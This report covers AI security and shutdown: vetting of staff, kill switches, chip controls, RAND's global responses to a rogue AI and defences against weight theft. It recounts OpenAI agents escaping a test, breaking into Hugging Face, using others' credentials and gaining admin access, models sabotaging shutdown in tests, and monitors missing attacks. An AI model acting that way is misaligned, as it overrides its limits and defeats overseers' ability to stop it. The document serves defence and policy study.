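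The rule also limits how far a company can cut its list of trusted staff. The draft requires two authorised people in each protected Red Zone at all times, which takes 336 hours of work a week. At 40 hours each, every zone needs nine people, not counting cover for illness and holidays. If each of the nine has a 2% chance of being someone who would steal, the chance that at least two would is still only about 1%.

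### Five levels of vetting

The draft standard sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, by how much access it gives to protected models and critical infrastructure. The checks and obligations become stricter at each level. These levels apply to people and are separate from RAND's SL1 to SL5, which apply to whole systems.

| Level | Checks and monitoring | Obligations |
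|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 (basic company access) | Baseline checks, repeated every 18 months; periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Standard confidentiality agreement; consent to monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Stricter than SenL-2 | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with referees | Giving notice of travel; accepting dual authorisation |
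| SenL-5 (custodians of the weights) | Interviews as for SenL-4, repeat screening every 13 months and intensive monitoring | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the company |

Only someone at SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Everyone else, including people at SenL-4, needs a SenL-5 employee beside them the whole time.

Employees at all five levels fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the long form that the US government uses for security clearances. A company can check the answers only against sources that private employers may lawfully use, such as referees and court records. It can't search intelligence files to find out whether a candidate has met a foreign agent. Thiergart and colleagues call the system the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but say that private vetting is "inherently limited".

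They list as an open question whether private vetting can ever be sufficient for SL5. If it can't, companies might need classified government contracts, arrangements for sharing information or new laws. Government help would be useful because a company has little chance of uncovering a trained foreign agent by itself, but it would not remove the risk. Montes and Snowden both held government clearances, and a check before hiring can't detect a decision that someone makes years later.

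Employers therefore have to keep vetting staff after hiring them, using both software and reports from colleagues. In the Google case, an alarm on large uploads to personal accounts might have stopped Ding in the first weeks. Nevo said people around an insider usually suspect something, so it matters greatly whether they report it. He thought teaching staff what to look for was very effective. The Montes case supports his claim that people suspect something, but also shows that a report is of little use if the investigation ends with one interview.

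### What the controls cost

The government's form asks about relatives, finances, foreign travel and past drug use, and a private employer that copied it would hold personal information that few companies have about their staff. In guidance that the draft reprints, NIST describes personnel records as especially useful because patterns of disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often precede some insider crimes. It also warns that using these records could raise significant privacy concerns and says that lawyers should take part. Most people who quarrel with a colleague are not about to steal anything, so a company that treated every quarrel as a warning would investigate many innocent people. It might also discourage staff from raising legitimate complaints, including about safety.

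Strict rules also make hiring harder. A skilled engineer who doesn't want to report travel or be intensively monitored can join a competitor that requires neither. Restrictions on former employees may be hard to enforce in California, where several leading AI companies are based, because the state bars most agreements that stop people from joining a rival.

Research would slow down as well. The draft bans interactive coding inside the Weight Enclaves, so a researcher there could not try a change, see the result and immediately try another. Researchers could still experiment more freely elsewhere on the protected network. Dual authorisation adds a delay because a second person must approve the action, and NIST advises organisations to consider the danger of that delay in an emergency.

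Suspecting people because of their nationality is also dangerous. The two most prominent criminal cases at US AI companies involve a Chinese citizen and a Saudi citizen, and Alfozan's links to Saudi Arabia have featured heavily in the arguments over bail. NIST's guidance on screening outside developers lists citizenship and nationality as possible criteria. A company can have good reason to ask about ties to a foreign government, because some governments put pressure on citizens abroad and their families.

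But nationality is a poor way to identify a thief. If one of 1,000 employees from a particular country were a spy, suspecting all of them would be wrong 999 times. It would also miss people like Montes and Snowden, who were US citizens. In Ding's case, a judge found proof of theft but not of intent to help China. The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage, in 2022 after critics said it cast suspicion on researchers of Chinese origin.

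AI companies also depend on researchers from many countries. US security clearances are generally open only to citizens, so a company that relied on them would exclude many of its experts from the most sensitive work. Checks based on a person's access, conduct and specific foreign ties would exclude fewer people. They would also make it easier for an employee whose family is threatened abroad to ask the security team for help. Employees are unlikely to ask if the team already treats them as suspects.

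## Can a dangerous AI be switched off?

None of these measures against theft lets a company stop its own model once it starts doing damage, which is the purpose of the off switch that 86% of voters want.

The AI Policy Institute, which ran that poll, describes three layers of control over an AI system. The upstream layer is access to the specialised chips that advanced models need. The midstream layer is the deployed model, where a developer can revoke access or restrict what the model does. The downstream layer is the physical site, including its power supply, network connection and doors. An AI that had spread around the world could be out of reach of all three controls, and governments might then consider shutting down infrastructure that no single company owns.

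| Kill switch | Who can use it | How fast | What else stops | Used or rehearsed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking accounts or API access | The developer, sometimes on a government's orders | Within hours | Customers' work that relies on the model | Anthropic used it in June 2026 |
| Stopping the model's processes | Whoever operates the computers | Probably minutes, once someone decides | Any training, tests or services that the processes were running | OpenAI used it in July 2026 |
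| Cutting a data centre's power or network | The site's operator | No published timings | Everything else on the same supply or connection | No published case involving a dangerous AI |
| Disabling chips remotely | Nobody, according to Nvidia | Depends on the design | Anything else that uses the chips | Only proposed |
| Shutting down regional or global infrastructure | Governments, with many private operators | From hours to never, depending on the method | Banking, public safety and much else | Governments have cut national internet access, but not to stop an AI |

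### Closing access

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic cut off all access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after releasing them. The US government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Officials spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at the company said the government then called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the legal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company announced the same day that it was complying.

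The Commerce Department had used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Fortune (2026) described this as a first for the US government. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

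The case shows that a developer can withdraw a model from a very large number of people within hours. Much of the delay came from the argument over whether to do it. The order was aimed at foreign nationals, but the shutdown cut off Americans too. Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, so the shutdown was easier to bear than losing a service with no substitute.

Anthropic complied but disputed the reason for the order. It tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, but if it is correct, the order removed one product while the same ability remained available in other models.

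Smaller versions of this switch target AI agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that lets an operator halt a single request, one agent or a whole company's account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the halt order works even if the agent tries to evade it. But an operator can block only the credentials it knows about, and in July OpenAI's models found and used other people's credentials.

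Closing accounts also does not stop a model that the developer is running internally, as OpenAI was when its models broke into Hugging Face.

### Stopping the model's processes

A running model consists of programs that whoever operates the computers can stop. OpenAI began doing this on 19 July 2026, after a security alert about its test. One of its agents had first reached the internet without permission 54 days earlier, and agents had first run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers eight days earlier. The company could have stopped the test at any point in those weeks, but the people with the authority to do so had not understood what was happening.

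OpenAI's monitoring software now pages researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It eventually aims to have a system that shuts down severe cases automatically.

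A pause within thirty minutes would have been fast enough in July, when the break-in took days. Whether it would be fast enough to stop a model from copying its own weights depends on the connection speed. At one gigabit per second, a one-terabyte file takes more than two hours to transfer, so the pause would come in time. At ten gigabits per second, the transfer would finish in about 13 minutes, before the pause. An egress limit, which slows outgoing data, would therefore give people more time to use the off switch.

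An automatic shutdown would be faster than a manual one, but it can act only on what the monitoring detects. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks in ten trials, according to Axios. The monitoring missed 20 of them in all ten trials, caught eight in all ten, and caught the other 12 in only some. These were deliberately difficult cases, so the figures don't measure how often the monitoring would miss ordinary misbehaviour, but they are a reason why a company can't assume that somebody will use the switch in time. More sensitive monitoring would catch more, but it would also cause more harmless work to be stopped.

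The switch also has to be out of the model's reach. On the day OpenAI started stopping the test runs, its agents gained administrator access to a research cluster that supported their test machines. An AI with the same control over the computers it runs on might be able to block a stop command or restart a run the operator had ended.

The AI Policy Institute notes that some advanced models have sabotaged shutdown instructions in controlled tests. Theorists had anticipated this problem, because a system built to pursue a goal usually can't achieve it once it is turned off, which gives it a reason to prevent shutdown. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues looked for a way to make a system accept shutdown without also making it try to cause shutdown, and found no fully satisfactory solution. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot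 that is unsure what a person wants. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to that person. Acting immediately is worth 0 on average, while letting the person veto the bad case is worth 5, so the robot does better if it leaves the switch alone. This incentive weakens if the robot becomes sure of what the person wants, or if the person often makes mistakes.

### Cutting the power or the network

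Cutting the power stops a computer regardless of what its software does. People on site can use the emergency controls that many data centres have for fires and electrical faults. Cutting the supply from outside is less certain to work, because data centres usually have batteries and generators to keep them running when the grid fails.

Disconnecting the network is less drastic than cutting the power. The model keeps running but can't reach anything outside, and the operator can quickly restore the connection after a false alarm. Investigators can also examine the computers' working memory, which a power cut would erase. However, a model that controls equipment inside the building could still do harm there.

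No company appears to have published a timed drill of either measure at an AI data centre. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper on extreme responses, suggests that authorities might prefer cutting power to a group of data centres or a region over more destructive options. It does not assess how well this would work, because its subject is measures with global reach.

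Axios pointed out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so "There's no single plug to pull." This is true of the hardware, but it matters less when one company operates all the computers, because its management software can usually send a stop command to every one. The popular idea of an off switch is right about a model that runs only in known data centres under one operator, as most closed models do today unless someone has stolen their weights.

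Preparation makes such a shutdown quicker. The operator needs an up-to-date list of where the model is running, a person on duty with the authority to stop it, and a stop command that staff have tested. Customers who rely on the model need a backup, because without one the person on duty may have good reason to hesitate.

The consequences of switching off an AI depend on what it is used for. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back a larger run until 28 August. The delays were expensive, but no one outside the company depended on an unfinished model. Switching off an AI that helped to run a hospital or a power grid could endanger people immediately. A company can reduce the disruption by limiting what the model may do instead of stopping it completely. A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require leading developers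 to be able to throttle or suspend a model as well as shut it down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

### Copies beyond recall

Everything above assumes that the operator controls every copy of the model. In November 2026 Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the model turned out to be dangerous, Moonshot could close its own service, remove the weights from its download page and ask other companies to stop offering the model. Governments could order companies in their jurisdiction to stop offering it too. But anyone who had already downloaded the weights could still run, copy and share them.

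The person running each copy can still switch it off by turning off the computer, but they may not want to, and nobody has a complete list of who has the file. An update can't fix the problem either, because users can keep the old version.

Stolen weights cannot be recalled for the same reason, and a thief is less likely than an open-model user to admit to having a copy. If a developer responded to a theft by shutting down its own service, its users would lose access to the model while the thief kept it.

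The largest models are somewhat easier to trace because they need so much hardware. Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so somebody would need at least 35 of them to hold the model. Storing each parameter in half a byte would reduce this to 18. Few individuals own that many, so most running copies would probably be at companies, universities or government bodies, or on rented servers. Authorities could find some of these, though not necessarily in countries that refused to help. A small model that fits on one desktop computer would be much harder to trace.

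### The dispute over chip shut-offs

Every copy of a model needs chips to run, so some researchers have proposed building the control into the chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, proposed chips that would work only with a valid "operating license", Axios reported. Withholding the licence would stop the chip whatever model it was running, including a stolen or openly released one.

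Someone hiding a smuggled chip could avoid an off signal by keeping the chip disconnected, but a chip that needed its licence renewed would eventually stop. However, a fault in the licensing system could also stop chips doing legitimate work. The think tank said that existing versions of the technology would need hardening against sophisticated tampering, and that countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate. Chips already in use without the mechanism would be unaffected unless an update could add it.

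Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rejected the idea of putting backdoors and kill switches in GPUs in August 2025. It was under pressure from two governments. US lawmakers had introduced the Chip Security Act in May to combat the smuggling of advanced chips to China. Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia's executives over suspected tracking features in its H20 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

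In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer, wrote that its chips have no kill switch and should not have one. He argued that a built-in control creates a single point of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia's processors are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic management as well as AI data centres, so an attacker who controlled the switch could do a lot of harm. He also argued that a kill switch would damage trust in US technology, and compared building one in to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car.

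His historical example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the NSA introduced in 1993. It was meant to protect communications while letting the government decrypt them with keys held in reserve. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government abandoned the programme after strong opposition.

The argument about a single point of failure is persuasive. Anyone able to disable millions of chips would hold a secret worth stealing, and that secret would be short enough to leak through channels far too slow to carry model weights. Other parts of Reber's argument apply less well to a published licensing scheme. He objected to controls that work "without user knowledge and consent", but buyers would know about an openly documented licence, even if they disliked it. A law could cover only the most powerful data-centre chips and exempt medical scanners. Nvidia also has a commercial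 interest in opposing such controls, because foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government could disable.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act mostly answer that they are not asking for a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* defends a system that checks only where a chip is. A trusted computer sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which limits how far away the chip can be:

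maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply takes one millisecond, the chip is at most 100 kilometres away along the cable. Delays elsewhere can make the chip seem farther than it is, but not closer. The Action Fund says the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 kilometres), needs only a software update and would not affect what the chip can do. Sites without a network connection could use inspections instead. The Action Fund also cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024.

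The Action Fund also says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars anyone from reading the law as *requiring* mechanisms that hinder a chip's operation. In August 2025 a news report quoted by Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* said that the bill left remote kill switches possible. A law can allow kill switches without requiring them, so both descriptions could be partly right.

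The two sides also disagree about whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that developers had already demonstrated location checks on Nvidia's H100 chips. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. A demonstration on a few chips doesn't prove that the system would work worldwide, but it makes the claim that tracking is infeasible hard to defend.

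The bill has other weaknesses. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) examined the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including "periodic" inspections. Rehman, who has no legal training, pointed out that a site's operators could hide smuggled chips if they knew when inspectors were coming. The department would also have up to a year to impose the first requirements. In mid-November, negotiators were still considering whether to include the bill in the annual defence act, whose final text was due in December.

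Nvidia has since made some concessions on smuggling. On 30 November it said it would tighten its export safeguards (CBS News, *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). Three days later its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing its chips (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

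A location check could help authorities find the building where a stolen or openly released model was running, and somebody there could then cut the power. The check alone cannot stop an AI, so it offers less than a remote shut-off would, but it avoids creating one control that could disable chips everywhere.

### Last-resort global options

Vermeer's RAND paper considers a case in which all of these measures have failed. He assumes that a rogue AI has spread or is about to spread around the world, can survive without human maintainers and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. He then examines three responses the United States might be able to attempt alone and at short notice. His analysis has little bearing on stopping a model in a few known data centres.

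The most destructive option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, produced by detonating nuclear warheads in space to damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimated that covering the mainland United States with a strong enough pulse would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, it might not work, because a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside to a tenth of its strength, and data centres may have similar protection. Shielding installed to stop spies from stealing model weights through radio leaks would reduce the field much further, and could therefore also protect a rogue AI.

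The damage to power grids and communications might hurt people more than it hurts the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concluded that the pulse may not be viable, and that cutting power locally would probably be better wherever authorities could identify the targets.

Shutting down the internet would be meant to stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. Governments have done this within their own borders. Egypt, for example, cut off almost all internet access for about five days during the protests of 2011. The global internet has no comparable central control, and Vermeer found problems with each of the three approaches he considered:

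- Withdrawing the routes that direct traffic between networks would require control of nearly all the largest network providers, most of which are probably outside the United States. A capable AI might also set up other routes.
- Disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses might be more feasible, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are based in the United States. But stored copies would keep many names working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
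- Physically disconnecting the whole internet would be impossible in any useful time. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, as well as hundreds of undersea cables, satellites and private links.

A partial shutdown could still slow the AI down, but it would disrupt finance, public safety and the control of essential services. None of the three approaches would remove the AI from computers it had already reached. People would have to do that separately, and without the internet to help them coordinate.

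Vermeer's last option was to fight the AI with other software. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer" AI would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. He thought these tools were more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, but still highly speculative. A hunter constrained enough to stay under human control might be too weak to win, although it could use whole data centres while the rogue AI scavenged for computing power. Ideally, the vermin would have a kill switch so that people could remove them afterwards, but the rogue AI might discover it and use it against them. Reber objects to chip shut-offs because of the same danger.

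Vermeer called his study preliminary, and he left out other options, including physical attacks on power stations or computing sites. He concluded that existing tools were unlikely to stop an AI that had already spread worldwide, so prevention was especially important. He also thought that planning with other countries and companies before a crisis could allow rapid local and national shutdowns, reducing the need for one country to attempt global action.

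*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further and calls for building in advance the capability to halt dangerous AI activities. It considers several futures and finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all of them except one it calls "Off Switch and Halt". That judgement depends on the institute's view, which many researchers reject, that AI development on its present course is very likely to end in human extinction. The case for planning local shutdowns is easier to accept, since even a much smaller risk could justify a list of contacts and an agreed procedure.

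Published rehearsals of a government response appear to have been discussions in which nobody disconnected anything. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes one exercise in which participants acted as a committee of senior US national security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who or what was behind the attack. Until officials know that, they can't tell which operator to call, or whether the operator is a victim or an enemy.

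## What do engineers build to keep the weights in?

Security specialists put most of their effort into preventing theft of the weights, because nobody can recall a stolen model. They use guards, locks and shielding, but they also redesign the computers so that even an intruder would struggle to take the weights out. One of their main tools is a physical limit on how fast data can leave, which popular accounts of AI containment rarely mention.

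### RAND's measures from SL3 to SL5

The lower levels on RAND's scale are mostly good ordinary security, such as strong passwords, prompt software updates and encrypted disks. At SL3 a company starts to restrict its own staff as well as outsiders, and at SL4 and SL5 it changes how its data centres work. Each level includes the measures from those below it.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
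| Where the weights are | A few central locations, on dedicated machines | Setups physically separate from other systems | A completely isolated network, or sealed devices that never release the weights |
| How people use them | Through software that makes copying difficult | Through specialised hardware that handles only simple requests | In person and never alone, except for essential production services |
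| Limit on output (RAND's examples) | 1% of the weights' size a year, for staff who run their own code on the weights | 5% a year across all network connections, with a hardware limit | 50 gigabytes a month by any route out of the isolated network |
| Independent layers of defence | Two | Four | Eight |

Under SL3, researchers can't make their own copies of the weights, and even authorised people can't open the file directly. They can send requests to the model through software that the security team has checked. If they need to run their own code on the weights, they use a machine that limits how much data comes out. For work that needs more freedom, they go to an isolated room, where guards make sure that no storage devices enter or leave. RAND suggests that no more than 100 people should have output-limited access, no more than 50 should be able to use the isolated room, and no more than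 20 should be able to copy the weights.

These rules would slow research. RAND pointed out that many existing tools for debugging models and studying how they work need full access to the weights, so a company would have to replace them. Some of its experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless access falls to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile.

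At SL4 the security team assumes that an attacker may already control some of the company's software, so it moves the most important protections into hardware. Any change to the code that handles the weights has to wait at least 24 hours for approval, so that an intruder who has taken over several employees' computers can't propose a change and approve it overnight. A test program inside the protected setup keeps trying to reach the internet, to check that the isolation still works. A similar check might have caught the open connections that let several companies' models out of their tests in 2026.

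RAND counts layers of defence as independent only if each should still protect the weights when all the others have failed. If an attacker has a 30% chance of getting past any one independent layer, the chance of getting past two is 9%, past four 0.8% and past eight less than 0.01%. But if the attacker bribes an administrator who controls three of the eight layers, only five are left. RAND therefore wants testers to attack each layer separately and to treat the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system.

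A company that sells access to its model can't keep every copy in an isolated network. For this case, RAND proposes a new kind of hardware security module. Organisations already use these sealed devices to protect their most important encryption keys, because the device can use a key without revealing it. An AI version would hold the weights, answer requests and allow limited fine-tuning, but it would have no function for releasing the weights. RAND knew of no working example in 2024 and said many design questions remained.

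### The draft SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of their standard in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group that Thiergart co-leads. They assume the strongest attacker on RAND's scale, with 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. The draft covers only measures that a company has to plan years ahead, such as those involving buildings and chips. It builds on NIST's catalogue of security controls, and later versions will add more of the ordinary controls.

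The main intended user is a company close to automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could manage without a public service. That makes a full air gap more practical. The protected network has no connection to outside networks and contains nothing the public can reach. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company could keep running its models for users at all under SL5.

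The network can still cover several sites, including offices in cities such as San Francisco. Thiergart said that companies would struggle to persuade their engineers to move to data centres in the desert. The links between sites run through encryptors, devices that scramble all data before it leaves the building. Each link needs at least two encryptors in series, from different manufacturers. If an attacker finds a flaw in one or has tampered with it in the factory, the other should still protect the data. The US National Security Agency applies the same principle, which it calls the "Rule of Two".

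The Weight Enclaves are inside this network. Anything that needs direct access to the weights happens there, including training, fine-tuning, answering requests and research into how the model works. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only code that the company has tested and signed. The signature lets the chips reject a program that somebody has altered or added without permission.

Experimental code, including code the model writes, runs on separate machines with few privileges within the protected network, to keep unchecked code away from the weights.

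New data has to come in from outside, as it does on any isolated network. Under the draft, this data first goes to a separate staging area, where software scans it for material that could sabotage a model, such as poisoned training examples, and people review anything the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that today's detection methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

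Enclaves also have to send out answers and research results, and the draft puts a physical cap on how fast data can pass from the enclave to the rest of the protected network. A thief who got the weights out of the enclave would still have to get them off that network.

### How an egress limit works

An egress limit works because model weights are very large and useful answers are mostly very small. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used.

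If a company keeps a one-terabyte model in an enclave and limits outgoing data to one megabit per second, copying the model out at that speed would take about 93 days. Requests and new data can still come in much faster.

Even an intruder who had taken over every computer in the enclave without setting off an alarm would need 93 days to copy the weights, using the whole connection. The model's real answers would then stop arriving, and staff would soon investigate. If the intruder used only a tenth of the connection and left the rest for ordinary work, copying the weights would take two and a half years.

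Most security software has to recognise an attack before it can stop it, but the cap slows every transfer, including one that looks normal. Thiergart and colleagues therefore rely on it to limit the loss when other defences fail.

The delay helps mainly by giving the company time to find the intruder. If the company had a 1% chance of finding the intruder each day, the intruder would have a 39% chance of finishing a 93-day copy and about a 1 in 11,000 chance of finishing one that took two and a half years. The 1% is only an illustration. A company that never looked for intruders would eventually lose the weights even through a very slow connection.

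The limit on how fast data can leave has to be in the hardware because an intruder with administrator rights could change a software setting. RAND suggests using cables that can't carry data faster than the limit. Every outgoing connection needs a limit, since an intruder could use one that engineers had overlooked. Guards also have to stop people from replacing the hardware or carrying out a drive.

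### How low can the cap be?

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief may be able to shrink weights at least sixteenfold, so a cap on outbound data needs a wide safety margin. In 2024, RAND recommended that companies assume the useful size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file, a factor that now looks low.

| Outgoing cap | 750-word answers it can carry a day | Time to copy one terabyte | Time if a tenth of the data is enough |
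|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kilobits per second | 240,000 | 2.5 years | 93 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 2.4 million | 93 days | 9 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 24 million | 9 days | 22 hours |
| 417 megabits per second | 1 billion | 5 hours | 32 minutes |

The cap causes little trouble when only a company's own staff use the model. At 100 kilobits per second, 2,000 employees could each receive 120 long answers a day. AI agents that write code around the clock might need much more bandwidth. Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing results inside the enclave and sending out only what people need. For example, the company could send out the model's final answer without its written reasoning. The model could also send out a short plan for an experiment, and a less capable model outside could write the code.

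A strict cap on output is impractical for a large public service. RAND's example for SL4 would limit a one-terabyte model's output to 50 gigabytes a year. A service that sends a billion long answers a day would reach that limit in about 16 minutes. Dividing the service among separate setups would help, but it would take about 33,000 of them to keep each one under the limit.

RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about output limits. Some thought they were an extremely useful defence that would barely affect legitimate use, while others thought they would severely harm legitimate use and still not work. The arithmetic supports the first view for internal research and the second for a popular chatbot.

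RAND's example figures also need care because they differ widely. For staff who run their own code on the weights, RAND suggests limiting total output to less than 1% of the weights' size a year, or 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. But it also suggests a monthly quota of one gigabyte for each of up to 50 accounts, which would allow up to 600 gigabytes a year. RAND said that setting the threshold accurately would take more research, and the draft standard does not set a figure.

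The method fails if a model's outputs are as large as its weights. An hour of video at five megabits per second is 2.25 gigabytes, so the output of a 20-gigabyte video model would match the size of its weights after about nine hours of video. Thiergart and colleagues say that a company in this position needs other controls. RAND also warned that output limits might become unworkable if small models became dangerous.

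A cap also does little to prevent distillation, which means training another model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation requires only the answers, which are supposed to leave the system, and not the weights. RAND's measures against it include limiting how many requests each account can make and watching for suspicious patterns.

### Checking the answers and making them smaller

A busy service needs a high cap, so an intruder could hide pieces of the weights among millions of real answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes a way to find them. The company records each request, the model's answer and the seed, a number that determines the random choices the model makes as it writes. A separate, trusted server then reruns a random sample of the requests.

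With the same seed, the model should choose almost exactly the same words, so an altered answer stands out. The match isn't perfect because computers round numbers as they calculate, and the result can depend on how busy the chips are. The researchers therefore estimated how likely a run without tampering was to produce each word or part of a word, and flagged the unlikely ones.

They tested the method on four openly available models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, they found that it limited an intruder who wanted to stay unnoticed to using less than 0.5% of the outgoing information for stolen data, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. They calculated that stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

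The protection is weaker for the busiest services. If a company sends out 4.5 terabytes a day, 0.5% of that is 22.5 gigabytes, enough to carry a one-terabyte file in 44 days. If the thief needs only a tenth of the file, the time falls to about four days.

The method also depends on conditions that a capable attacker would try to break. The checking server and the records must be secure, and the intruder must not be able to predict which answers the server will check. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that there are no side channels. They point out that the same checks can reveal bugs in the service, even if they never catch a thief.

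Another approach is to compress the legitimate answers so that the company can lower the cap. A language model can help because it predicts which words are likely to come next, and a compression program can store predictable words in very few bits. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* applied this method to chatbot conversations and reduced the answers to an average of 18% of their size in a simple text encoding. Versions of the model trained for each topic reduced them to 9%.

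The receiver needs the same language model as the sender to decompress the text, and both copies must make exactly the same predictions. A tiny rounding difference between the two computers can make the rest of a message unreadable. Asking the model to shorten its answer saves still more space but may remove something the user needed.

The paper's most extreme method sends only ten bits. A small model attempts a problem and generates ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. A large model inside the protected area answers them, and the small model revises its solution. In tests with two of Anthropic's models, the researchers looked at problems that the large model could solve and the small one had first got wrong. After revising, the small model solved 23% to 72% of the easier problems and 7% to 38% of the harder ones.

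The ten-question results are much weaker evidence that a company could lower its cap than the compression results are. The 72% came from only 12 problems. The small model often did almost as well when it answered its own questions. On one set of school-level maths problems, it recovered 19% on its own and 23% with the large model's help. The large model also had the correct solutions when it answered, which it would not have in real use.

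### What confidential computing adds

When an ordinary server decrypts the weights to use them, anyone who controls the server can copy them from its memory. Confidential computing reduces this risk by keeping the decrypted weights inside a protected part of the chip, which encrypts sensitive data again before passing it to the rest of the computer.

Through a process called attestation, the chip can also prove its identity and show what software it booted. The owner of the weights can then withhold the decryption key from a machine that somebody has replaced or altered. This would be especially useful to a company that rents servers from a provider, because the provider's administrators could run the machine without being able to read the weights.

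Support for confidential computing was one of two points on which RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed, although the technology was not ready for everyday use on AI chips in 2024. According to RAND, to protect weights properly, the protected part of the chip must generate the key and never release it. It must run only prespecified, audited and signed code that outputs nothing except the model's answers. It must also resist physical attacks, which the makers of current products do not promise.

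Thiergart and colleagues found further gaps in Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The chips rely on the computer's central processor to isolate their memory and check their code, so a weakness in the processor could expose the weights. The draft calls for AI chips that do both jobs themselves and encrypt the data they send to one another.

An intruder could misuse even signed code by running approved operations in an order that nobody has checked. Thiergart and colleagues describe two possible remedies, a chip that accepts only approved sequences and larger blocks of code that the company has checked as a whole. They leave open whether either would work for training and research, where the code changes often.

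Confidential computing and the egress limit work well together because they fail in different ways. In confidential computing, the chip keeps an intruder on the server from reading the weights. If the chip has an undiscovered flaw, the egress limit still restricts how fast the intruder can copy the weights out.

### What companies have done

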